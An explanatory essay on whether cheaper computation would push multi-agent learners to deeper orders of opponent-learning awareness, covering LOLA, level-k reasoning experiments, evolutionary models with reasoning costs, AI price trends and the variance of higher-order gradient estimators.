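# Would cheap computation lead AI agents to ever deeper learning awareness?

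## Learning awareness, depth of reasoning, and why cost might limit them

In systems of several artificial agents, learning awareness means taking into account that the other agents learn and that one's own behaviour affects what they learn. An agent can treat the others as simple learners or, at a deeper level, as agents that are modelling it in turn, and so on. The question is whether agents stay at shallow levels because deeper reasoning takes more computation, and whether cheap computation would therefore lead them to ever deeper levels.

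### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses payoffs that recur in later work. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does (0 rather than −1 if the other cooperates, −2 rather than −3 if the other defects). If both players defect for this reason, each gets −2, although each would have got −1 if both had cooperated.

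In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each get −1 per round, while two players who always defect each get −2. Both pairs are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and the repeated game has infinitely many others. The equilibrium that two learning agents reach depends on how they learn.

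If the players remember only the last round, a strategy consists of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With so few numbers, a formula gives the long-run payoff of any pair of strategies. An agent can use this formula to calculate exact gradients, which give its learning steps without sampling error.

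### From the naive learner to LOLA

Write $\theta^1$ for the numbers that fix agent 1's behaviour (here the five probabilities), $\theta^2$ for agent 2's, and $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for agent 1's expected long-run payoff. A naive learner computes the gradient of its payoff, which is the direction in which small changes to its own numbers raise that payoff fastest, and takes a step of size $\delta$ in that direction:

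$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Agent 1 treats agent 2's parameters as constants when it updates its own. But agent 2 is updating at the same time, and each agent's change alters what is best for the other. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls this kind of training myopic. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners with random starting points will very likely learn to defect.

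Foerster and colleagues changed what the agent maximises. Under their rule, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), agent 1 maximises $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$, its payoff against the opponent as the opponent will be one learning step from now. It assumes that the opponent is naive, so the expected step is $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, where $\eta$ is the opponent's step size. Agent 1's own numbers appear inside that expression, so by behaving differently agent 1 can change which way agent 2 will move. The LOLA update is

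$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The first gradient is the one a naive learner follows. The last term is a product of two quantities. One, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$, measures how much agent 1 gains or loses as each of the opponent's parameters changes. The other, $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how much a small change in agent 1's behaviour changes the opponent's gradient. Their product measures how much agent 1 can gain by changing that gradient. If the opponent does not learn, $\eta$ is zero and the rule reduces to the naive one.

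In the prisoner's dilemma, the term works roughly as follows. Suppose agent 1 becomes a little more likely to cooperate after agent 2 has cooperated than after agent 2 has defected. Cooperating now earns agent 2 more reward than before, so agent 2's next learning step shifts it towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1. The last term counts this indirect gain and pushes agent 1 towards reciprocity, which is how two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in most of Foerster and colleagues' runs with exact gradients.

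The published rule omits a term that full differentiation of the look-ahead payoff would give, $\delta\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, by which agent 1 adjusts to where the opponent is about to be. Foerster and colleagues dropped it because they wanted to study how an agent steers its opponent. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) keeps both the anticipation term and the steering term. Much of the confusion between kinds of depth comes from failing to distinguish anticipating an opponent's step from influencing it.

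### Higher orders

An agent that uses LOLA is no longer naive, so a LOLA opponent that models it as naive has it wrong. The obvious repair is to replace the assumed naive step with a LOLA step. Willi and colleagues write the general rule as a recursion. They use losses, which the agents minimise; in terms of payoffs, with $h_i^{n}$ for agent $i$'s update at order $n$ and $\alpha$ for the step size, it reads

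$$h_1^{n+1}=\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+h_2^{n}),\qquad h_2^{n+1}=\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1+h_1^{n},\;\theta^2)$$

with $h^{-1}=0$. An agent of order 0 expects the other to stand still, which makes it a naive learner. An agent of order 1 expects a naive step and is a LOLA agent. An agent of order 2 expects a LOLA step, and so on.

Each order of the recursion also takes more computation because it needs one higher derivative of the payoff. A naive step contains first derivatives. LOLA differentiates through that step, so it needs second derivatives, and an order-2 agent differentiates through a LOLA step, so it needs third derivatives. Foerster and colleagues found the third-order terms tractable when the exact value of the game is known, but typically difficult to estimate from sampled play because the estimates vary so much.

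Two identical agents of any finite order each model the other as one order lower than it is. Their models of each other become correct only in the limit of infinite order, and Willi and colleagues prove that the agents' updates do not always converge as the order increases, even in simple games. Foerster and colleagues had already asked whether LOLA would set off an arms race of ever higher orders. In their one small test, an order-2 agent gained nothing by facing a LOLA agent.

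### Depth of reasoning is a different hierarchy

Economists have studied another scale, the level-k model, for much longer. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, usually choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. In one game, a large group of people each name a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player names about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, reports that experimenters usually place most people at level 1 or 2 and very few at level 3 or above.

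Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, distinguishes two reasons why a player may stop at level 2. The player may run out of time or ability, or may believe that the others stop at level 1 and see no use in going on. Liu shows that we cannot tell from observed behaviour which reason applies. Cheaper computation would loosen the first constraint directly, but it would affect the second only if it also changed what players believe about one another.

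In the prisoner's dilemma, level-k players at every level above 0 defect, because defecting is the best reply both to a random player and to a defector. An agent of order 1 in learning awareness, by contrast, has a reason to reciprocate. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, conclude that a round-by-round analysis cannot reveal a player's depth of reasoning in this game, so they apply level k to whole strategies. Their 394 student subjects picked one of ten strategies for the entire repeated game and stated what they expected others to pick, and the answers of a substantial share of them fitted level 1 or level 2. A level-2 player in this sense may well cooperate to keep a partner cooperating, but she still takes the partner's strategy as given and does not try to change which strategy the partner will learn to use.

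*K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues, 2025) is an intermediate case. Its agents apply the level-k recursion to learning steps. Each computes its gradient against the others' updated policies, then against the policies the others would adopt in reply to that, and so on. Each agent treats the predicted policies as fixed when it computes its own step, so it anticipates the others' learning without trying to influence it. Reddi and colleagues number their levels differently from the orders of learning awareness. They count an ordinary learning step, which is order 0, as level 1, and suggest that LOLA, which is order 1, might count as level 2.

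### Invasion and stability

Evolutionary models are used to study which types would spread in a population where successful types are imitated more or have more offspring. *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) gives the standard test. If everyone in a population is of type $x$ except for one rare newcomer of type $y$, the newcomer's invasion fitness is $s_x(y)=\Pi_x(y)-\Pi_x(x)$, which is what $y$ earns among the $x$'s minus what the $x$'s earn among themselves. Type $y$ can invade if this is positive, and $x$ is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade it.

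In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy can outscore every partner it meets and still fail to spread. Each round here counts 0.96 as much as the one before, as in Foerster and colleagues' work, and totals are scaled so that −1 every round gives −1. A lone defector among tit-for-tat players gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a total of −1.92. It outscores each partner, which gets −2.04, but it cannot invade because the tit-for-tat players get −1 with each other. Defectors get −2 with each other, so a lone tit-for-tat player, which gets −2.04 among them, narrowly fails to invade. Likewise, an order-2 agent that outscores its LOLA partners spreads among them only if it also scores higher against them than they score with each other.

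Many models then track the mix of types with replicator dynamics, in which a type's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when its payoff is below it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies the same equation to language-model agents, starting from three types in equal numbers.

### What carries over to learning agents

Most evolutionary models of sophistication concern reasoning about actions. Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smartn Players*, drew players from a hierarchy of "smartness" that parallels iterated rationalizability, the step-by-step discarding of choices that no sensible player would make. Mohlin let level-k types and their close relatives compete under replicator dynamics and found that fairly unsophisticated types survive in several kinds of game. He left out the cost of reasoning, remarking that it could only strengthen the case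 for lower types. In contrast, Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, found that individuals who can learn what others want keep their advantage in unfamiliar situations, provided the cost of this ability is small enough.

In these models, the payoff to a level of reasoning depends on the other agents in the population, and the same should hold for learning agents. A population of shallow reasoners is therefore not by itself evidence that deeper reasoning takes a lot of computation.

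It is less clear that the particular results transfer. In a level-k model, the deeper player gains by predicting a choice she cannot change, whereas a learning-aware agent gains by changing what the other agent learns. The difficulty of going deeper also differs. Each further level of reasoning about actions requires working out one more best reply, while each further order of learning awareness requires estimating a higher derivative, with whatever error that introduces.

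Two models come closer to learning. Mohlin's *Evolution of theories of mind* (2012) also analyses players who reply to the average of past play instead of to a random choice, and a level-k player still works out k best replies in succession. In Couto and colleagues' model, evolution acts on how strongly a player's learning responds to differences in payoff. This responsiveness grows without limit in many prisoner's dilemmas, but in many snowdrift games (where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate) it settles at a finite value, even though the model includes no cost of thinking. Neither model includes an agent that sets out to influence how another learns.

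### What an extra order might cost

An agent's cost limit is the depth at which one more level would cost it more than it gains. People seem to face such a cost. Gill and Rosokha cite two experimental studies in which players who reasoned at higher levels also thought for longer. For learning agents, the cost could take four forms.

- Computation: each order differentiates through one more layer of the opponent's assumed learning.
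- Samples: an agent without an exact formula for its payoff has to learn from plays of the game, and deeper models may need more of them.
- Estimation variance: gradients estimated from a limited number of plays are noisy, and higher derivatives are noisier.
- Brittleness: a detailed model of an opponent can do more harm than a crude one if it is wrong about the opponent's learning rule, step size or order.

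Cheaper processors directly reduce the cost of computation. They help with samples and noise only where an agent can simulate games instead of playing them, and they do not correct a wrong model. Some of these problems already arise at order 1. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's main weaknesses as needing to know the opponent's learning rule, relying on high-variance derivatives, and accounting only for immediate effects.

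The simplest view is that the cost of computation limits depth, so agents go a little deeper each time that cost falls. Samples and noisy estimates may set the limit instead, and cheaper arithmetic does not by itself make samples easier to get or estimates less noisy. Another possible limit is the opponent model, which can be wrong in more ways with each added order. Extra depth may also stop helping even when computation is free, because an agent gains nothing by out-modelling an opponent that already reciprocates. Finally, agents may not need to climb order by order. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), a method from 2022, an agent learns from experience how to influence another's learning over a long stretch. It has no explicit model of the opponent, so no order can be assigned to it.

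## The view that cost is what limits depth, so cheaper computation will raise it

The simplest explanation for shallow agents is that each level of depth takes computation, and an agent stops when another level isn't worth it. Cheaper computation would then make deeper levels worthwhile. Economists have modeled human reasoning this way and tested the model in experiments, and several evolutionary models also penalize agents for thinking. This work concerns depth of reasoning, or skill at reading and deceiving others. Applying it to learning awareness requires assuming that an extra order also brings some benefit and takes some computation, and that the agent or its designer responds to both.

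### A rule for when to stop

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, describe a player who climbs the levels of the level-k model one step at a time, starting from a default action that takes no thought about strategy. Write $v_i(k)$ for the value to player $i$ of the $k$-th step once she has done the earlier ones, and $c_i(k)$ for the extra cost of that step. She stops at

$$K(c_i,v_i)=\min\{k:\; c_i(k)\le v_i(k)\ \text{ and }\ c_i(k+1)>v_i(k+1)\}$$

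which is the first step that is worth its cost when the next one is not. If the cost never exceeds the value, $K$ is infinite. Lowering the cost of every step can raise her depth or leave it unchanged, but it can never reduce it, and the same holds for raising the value of every step. Alaoui and Penta do not claim that people make this calculation. They claim only that people's depth changes with payoffs as if they did.

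Because the player looks only one step ahead, she may stop at a costly step even if everything beyond it would be easy. Alaoui and Penta give the example of someone who, after a few laborious rounds, sees the pattern in the game and can then continue with almost no effort. As the value of thinking rises, her depth increases one step at a time and then jumps to infinity. A computer program can continue this way from the start, because the procedure that derives level 2 from level 1 also derives level 3 from level 2. The program needs no new insight, so the only cost is running it. This is a good reason to expect machines to respond more strongly than people to a fall in cost. But if the cost of some step is effectively infinite, no increase in the value of thinking will move the player past it.

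In this model, a player's depth only sets a ceiling on her behaviour. As in Liu's account, a player who expects her opponent to stop early acts below her own limit, so cheaper computation changes her play only if she believes it has become cheaper for her opponent too. This condition helps the view in the case of AI agents, because a fall in the market price of computation reaches everybody who buys it, and everybody can know that it does.

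Two of Alaoui and Penta's assumptions are easier to defend for people thinking about a game than for learning agents. The first is that a further step never has negative value, since a player can ignore an insight she does not need. An agent that builds its learning step on a model of the opponent cannot so easily ignore the model when it is wrong. The second is that $v_i$ is the value the player expects from thinking, which may differ from what she gains. Agents that spread by earning more, or that developers keep because they perform well, would respond to the actual gain.

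### People reason further when it pays more

Alaoui and Penta tested the rule on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names one less than the other gets a 20-token bonus, and if both name the same number, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores strategy names 20, a level-1 player names 19, a level-2 player 18, and so on. In the high-stakes version the bonus is 80 tokens. The larger bonus leaves every best reply unchanged, so in the model it raises the value of each step without changing its cost. The students faced a new opponent each time and did not see their results until the end, which kept them from learning by experience.

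The participants named lower numbers when the bonus was larger. Alaoui and Penta had divided them into two groups, either by subject of study or by score on a reasoning test. For maths and science students and high scorers, the average choice was between 17.3 and 18.0 with the small bonus and between 16.8 and 17.1 with the large one. For humanities students and low scorers, it fell from about 16.9 to about 15.6. In nearly every comparison, the most common choices moved from levels 1 and 2 to levels 2 and 3. The averages alone would be weak evidence, because someone who picks a number from 11 to 20 at random also averages 15.5. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the shift in the most common choices.

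Quadrupling the bonus thus lowered the average choice by between 0.5 and 1.5. The students who reasoned furthest did not profit from doing so. The reasoning ends at 11, because both players choosing 11 is the only outcome that neither would want to change alone, but choosing 11 earned the least in almost every version of the experiment. The best choice was 17 or 18, since most opponents had stopped reasoning early.

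The students' beliefs about their opponents also mattered. With the small bonus, the maths students and high scorers named higher numbers when they played against a member of the other group whose own opponent was also from that group. With the large bonus, this difference disappeared. Alaoui and Penta infer that these students expected the others to reason nearly as far as they did when the bonus made the effort worthwhile.

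Other experiments give the same account weaker support. Goeree and Holt had people play the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount from 180 to 300, both receive the lower amount, and the one who named more also pays a transfer to the other. With a transfer of 180, about 80% of players named amounts near the bottom. With a transfer of 5, about 80% named amounts near the top, although reasoning all the way through leads to 180 in both cases. Alaoui and Penta explain the difference by how much each step of reasoning is worth. On their assumptions, each of the first few steps is worth only 8 when the transfer is 5, while every step is worth at least 179 when the transfer is 180. A moderate cost of thinking therefore stops players early when the transfer is 5 and does not stop them when it is 180. However, a player who takes only one step, responding to an opponent who names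 amounts at random, would also name 290 with the small transfer and 180 with the large one. The result therefore doesn't show whether people reasoned further or did the same reasoning with different payoffs.

In *Cost of Reasoning and Strategic Sophistication*, Zhao (2020) changed the cost of reasoning instead of the reward by adding cognitive load, a second mental demand that leaves less capacity for the game. Subjects' levels of reasoning shifted systematically, and the shifts mostly matched Alaoui and Penta's model when subjects were more able or faced less able opponents. Zhao also found that people often reason below their own limit because of what they believe about the opponent. Together, the experiments give good evidence that cost and reward affect people's depth of reasoning within about the first three levels. None of them involves a player who tries to influence how another learns.

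### What the price does in evolutionary models

If deeper types earn more after subtracting the cost of their thinking, evolution should favour them whether or not anyone decides to think harder. The models partly support this, but cost plays a different role in each.

In Robalino and Robson's model, cost decides whether a single improvement in how players learn survives. Players meet in a game with several stages, and the number of possible outcomes keeps growing. Simple reinforcement learners treat each unfamiliar situation as a new problem. Sophisticated players infer others' preferences from their choices and use them when a new combination of outcomes comes up. If new outcomes arrive at a moderate rate, a sophisticated type takes over the whole population, even against simple learners who play perfectly the second time they meet a situation. This happens because new situations keep arriving,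 so how players handle a situation the first time matters most.

This advantage survives only if the fixed deduction from payoffs for thinking in each game is small, so lowering that deduction could tip a population from simple to sophisticated players. Further reductions would have no effect, because the model has no higher level of sophistication. The model also rules out shaping, because players come from large populations and meet at random. No individual's choice affects what the others learn, so no one ever gains by hiding their preferences.

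In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2015) give each individual preferences and a cognitive level, with each higher level costing more. Two individuals of the same level can see each other's preferences. When their levels differ, the higher one sees the lower one's preferences and can make the lower one believe anything about what the higher one will do.

For games without ties between payoffs, Heller and Mohlin prove that a population can be stable only if everyone plays the action that gives the pair the highest total payoff. When being at level 2 lowers a player's payoff only slightly, that action must also be an equilibrium, and everyone in the stable population is at the lowest level, with no deceivers. This is because a deceiver gains nothing when all play the same way, while the ability to deceive still lowers its payoff.

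If the best joint action is not an equilibrium, no population is stable when deception costs little. Suppose that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used by Foerster and colleagues, everyone cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. A newcomer of the same level who wants to defect is recognized as a defector. A newcomer at level 2 can pass for a cooperator and get 0 where the others get −1, so he gains if his extra level costs less than one point. In the journal version of *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), the higher type can deceive in only some matches and observes preferences in the rest. Under some further assumptions, an efficient outcome is then stable exactly when the gain from deviating alone is smaller than what they call the effective cost of deception. Lowering that cost can therefore destroy cooperation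 without settling the population at any greater depth.

Rock-paper-scissors comes closest to supporting the cost view. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a higher-level player always beats a lower-level one. Heller and Mohlin construct a stable mix of levels in which higher-level players win more often, and their extra winnings exactly equal their extra cognitive costs. Nobody in the mix can have a level that costs more than 2 in total, which is the difference between always winning and always losing. Suppose each level above the first costs 0.5. The highest possible level is then 5. If the cost per level falls to 0.05, the highest possible level is 41. The maximum rises almost in inverse proportion to the cost per level, because beating an opponent is worth as much at level 40 as at level 2.

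The direction of the effect also depends on which part of thinking is penalised. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a penalty on complexity favours a simple fixed action when agents play only one game. When they play many games, a large enough penalty on each parameter that serves only one context can favour agents that maximise subjective utility, which is a more general way of deciding. Reducing the penalty on storing context-specific rules could then make general reasoning less advantageous.

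### How the work grows from one level to the next

How much depth cheaper computation adds depends on how much more work each level requires. The most favourable case for depth is the method in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019). Its agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected long-run reward for each action in each situation. A level-2 agent keeps one table for itself and a second that estimates the opponent's. After every move it updates the opponent's table, predicts the opponent's next action from it, and uses that prediction to update its own table. A level-$k$ agent stores $k$ tables and updates each once per move, so time and memory grow in proportion to $k$.

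Gallego and colleagues found that run time rose roughly linearly from level 0 to level 3 in small games, so each level added about the same amount of time. The level-2 agent took about 1.6 times as long as an ordinary Q-learner in a game about dividing resources among several targets, and about twice as long in a small grid world where a regression model replaced the tables. The added time stays small because the agent uses each observed move to update every table. This requires the agent to see the opponent's actions and rewards. The higher-level agents here predict the opponent but don't try to influence what it learns.

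Without stored tables, the work multiplies with each level. Suppose an agent considers four moves, and for each one simulates an opponent who considers four replies, each with its own simulation of the first agent, and so on. One level takes 4 simulations, two take 16 and five take 1,024. Gallego and colleagues make a related point about planning methods in which each agent holds beliefs about the other's beliefs without end. They say such methods become workable only when the hierarchy is cut short.

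Higher-order LOLA is probably closer to the multiplying case. Computing a gradient automatically takes up to a few times as much computation as the original calculation. Each order differentiates through the update of the order below, so the computation can grow by a similar factor each time. The calculation is still small in a game with five parameters per player and a known payoff formula, but not with a large neural network, where the agent also needs enough play to estimate the derivatives.

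### How much depth a price cut buys

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the $k$-th level is worth $0.5^k$, so each level is worth half as much as the one before. If every level costs 0.01, the agent stops at level 6, which is worth about 0.016, because level 7 is worth only about 0.008. If the cost falls to 0.001 per level, the agent stops at level 9.

Now suppose the first level costs 0.01 and each further level costs four times as much as the one before, as in the nested simulation example. The agent stops at level 2, because level 3 would cost 0.16 and is worth 0.125. After a tenfold price cut, it stops at level 3. The table extends the calculation to two more price cuts.

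| Cost of the first level | Stopping level if every level costs the same | Stopping level if the cost quadruples with each level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.00001 | 16 | 6 |

Ignoring rounding to whole levels, each tenfold cut in cost adds $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ levels in the first case and $\log_8 10\approx 1.1$ in the second. Depth therefore rises only logarithmically as cost falls. Only the ratio of value to cost matters here, so a fourfold rise in value has the same effect as a fourfold cut in cost, adding 2 levels in the first case and about 0.7 in the second. If the value of a step rises in proportion to the bonus, the students in Alaoui and Penta's experiment, who moved by 0.5 to 1.4 levels, were mostly nearer to the second case.

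The logarithm comes from the assumption that each level is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If every level had the same value and the same cost, an agent would stay at level 0 when the cost was just above the value and would have no limit on its depth when the cost was just below it. Contests like rock-paper-scissors, where the only gain comes from being at a higher level than the opponent, behave more like this. The value may also drop to zero after one or two levels, and then cheaper computation would not add further depth. The cost view is strongest for contests and weaker where two agents mainly need to reach a cooperative arrangement and keep it.

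### Whether thinking is getting cheaper

AI companies charge for their language models by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. For an agent built on such a model, the price that matters is for a given amount of reasoning at a given quality. Estimates of how fast that price is falling differ enormously.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reviews several estimates of how fast AI prices are falling. Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. Emberson and Roodman estimated in 2026 that the cost of completing tasks had fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning,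 mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

These figures mostly track the price of the cheapest model that can reach a given score. Zhu's estimate is closer to a general price index. He combined about 21,000 posted prices with a capability scale that he fitted to benchmark scores, to estimate how the price of a token changed at constant capability between January 2025 and July 2026. His main estimate is a fall of about 40% a year, with an interval from roughly 10% to 59%. All of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The prices of models already on sale hardly changed, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

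Zhu acknowledges how much his estimate depends on the capability scale. Six of the benchmarks that anchor it show signs that models may have seen the questions in training. He estimated the yearly fall in price with and without these six, using three methods of handling measurement error, and got results from about 29% to 59%. Leaving the six out lowers the estimate considerably under two of the three methods. He also used list prices, which don't reflect the discounts that large customers negotiate.

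Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task, which is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses, fell at constant quality. This is weak evidence against a fall, because the token counts come from one round of measurement in July or August 2026, which he had to apply to all the earlier months. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models in Emberson and Roodman's data on the cheapest ways to complete tasks, and Zhu says his series cannot test their result.

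Applied to the invented example above, the estimates imply very different rates of climb.

| Estimate | Fall in price per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Levels gained per year, constant cost | Levels gained per year, quadrupling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, highest | 900-fold | 4 months | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13-fold | 11 months | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Cottier and colleagues, lowest | 9-fold | 13 months | 3.2 | 1.1 |
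| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months | 2.3 to 3.3 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Zhu, per token | about 40% | 54 months | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The gap between the first row and the last matters more than any single entry. An agent that only needs a fixed quality of reasoning can switch to the cheapest model that provides it, so the upper rows describe its costs better. An agent that needs one of the best models, perhaps because its opponents use them, faces rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year because the models are bigger and reason at greater length.

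That rise partly fits the cost view, since people bought more thinking as each unit got cheaper. But they bought it for mathematics, coding and other work, and modelling opponents competes with those uses for an agent's tokens. If a thousand more tokens earn more when used on the task itself than on modelling what the other agent expects, the agent won't use them for modelling, however cheap they become.

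The published prices are also a poor guide to the costs of agents that learn by gradient methods such as LOLA. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the fall in prices to better algorithms, which they estimate make language models about three times as efficient each year. These improvements do not reduce the computation needed for a third derivative. A LOLA agent still benefits from cheaper hardware, but its costs probably fall more slowly than the fixed-performance estimates suggest.

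## The view that samples and noisy estimates set the limit

Even an agent that could compute a third derivative instantly would still need data to compute it from. Few games have an exact payoff formula like that of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. If the agents are neural networks, or the rules of the environment are unknown, an agent can learn how a change in its behaviour affects its payoff only by playing and averaging the results. On this view, the depth of learning awareness depends on how many games an agent can play, and more computing power helps only to the extent that it lets the agent play more of them.

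### Why each derivative is noisier than the last

An agent can estimate its gradient without knowing the rules of the game. For each move it made, it computes the score, the direction in which changing its parameters would make that move more likely. It adds up the scores over a game, multiplies the sum by its total payoff, and averages this product over many games. Following this estimate makes moves that tend to go with high payoffs more likely.

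Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the two agents' summed scores and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for their total payoffs. The naive learner's gradient and the matrix of second derivatives in LOLA are

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1=\mathbb{E}\,[R_1G_1],\qquad \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2=\mathbb{E}\,[R_2\,G_1G_2^{T}]$$

Each summed score averages zero but varies randomly from game to game, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of rounds. A naive learner's estimate contains one summed score, LOLA's contains a product of two, and an order-2 agent's contains products of three.

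An invented example shows how quickly the noise builds up. Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds and each agent cooperates with probability $\tfrac12$ in every round, whatever has happened before. Each agent has a single parameter, the log-odds of cooperating, so the score of every move is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. The total payoff is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, regardless of how anyone plays, so all the true derivatives are zero and anything an agent estimates is noise.

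| Derivative | Typical error from one game | Games needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First (naive learner) | 5 | 2,500 |
| Second (LOLA) | 25 | 62,500 |
| Third (order 2) | about 176 | about 3.1 million |

Estimating the third derivative takes about 50 times as many games as estimating the second. This factor is roughly proportional to the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds it would be about 500. A LOLA agent also multiplies the estimated matrix by another estimated gradient, which adds more error.

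### What sampling did to LOLA

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, once with exact gradients and once with gradients estimated from play. Agents using estimated gradients played 4,000 games in parallel for each learning step and used a critic, a second learned function that predicts future payoff, to reduce the noise. The table gives the results at the end of 50 training runs.

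| Agents | Gradients | Probability of playing tit-for-tat | Payoff per round (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) |
| Two naive learners | sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) |
| Two LOLA agents | exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) |
| Two LOLA agents | sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) |

Sampling made LOLA less reliable, but it still led mostly to cooperation. The percentages are not simple counts of runs, since 66.4% of 50 runs would be 33.2 runs, and naive learners score about 20% although they nearly always defect. The payoffs are easier to interpret, and those of the two LOLA pairs differ by 0.11, about twice the standard error of the difference if the runs are independent. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the probability that LOLA agents played the equilibrium fell from 98.8% to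 93.2%.

These losses are small, come from small games, and concern only order 1. Foerster and colleagues tested an order-2 agent using exact gradients, so their test doesn't show how many samples order 2 would need.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests sampled LOLA in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gains a point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses two points if the coin was its colour. Two naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's parameters from its play, which adds more noise.

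### Estimators that reduce the noise

Some of the trouble with higher derivatives came from computing them incorrectly rather than from noise. Standard software for training neural networks differentiates a stand-in objective that treats the sampled payoffs as fixed numbers. This gives the correct first derivative, but the payoffs also depend on the parameters, so differentiating a second time loses terms. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one random draw in which the true second derivative is −4 and the standard method gives −2.

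Foerster and colleagues fix this by multiplying each payoff by a factor that always equals 1 but has the right derivative. Let $\tau$ be the sum of the log-probabilities of all the random choices that influenced the payoff, and let $\bar\tau$ be the same number, which the software treats as a constant. The factor is $e^{\tau-\bar\tau}$. Its value is $e^0=1$, and its derivative is the summed score. Each further differentiation brings in the scores again in the right places, and Foerster and colleagues prove that the average of the estimates equals the true derivative at every order. A programmer can therefore get a third or fourth derivative with almost no extra work. But even though the estimates are right on average, it can still take millions of games to get a useful one.

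Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, say that the original method's variance is unacceptably high and has limited the use of higher derivatives. They rewrite the objective so that, at every order, an agent can replace the sampled payoff after a move with the move's advantage, which is how much better it is than the agent's average move in that situation. A critic estimates the advantage from all the games played so far, so the agent doesn't depend on the luck of a single game. With a perfect critic, the derivatives vary less and are still correct on average. But the critic has to learn from samples, and any errors it makes cause systematic errors in the derivatives.

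Farquhar and colleagues also add a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of past moves on higher derivatives. The noisiest terms combine the scores of moves many rounds apart, so a pair of moves $k$ rounds apart gets the weight $\lambda^k$. At $\lambda=1$ every pair counts fully, and at $\lambda=0$ only simultaneous moves count. They tested the method on small random decision problems with five states and four actions, where they could calculate the true derivatives, and on simulated control tasks with a single learner.

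A low $\lambda$ is a particular problem for opponent shaping because reciprocity links one agent's move to the other's reply in a later round. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 would remove the effect that LOLA depends on. At $\lambda=0.9$, a reply one round later keeps 90% of its weight and a reply ten rounds later keeps 35%. An agent could then learn something like tit-for-tat from fairly low-noise estimates, but slower forms of reciprocity would mostly disappear from its gradient.

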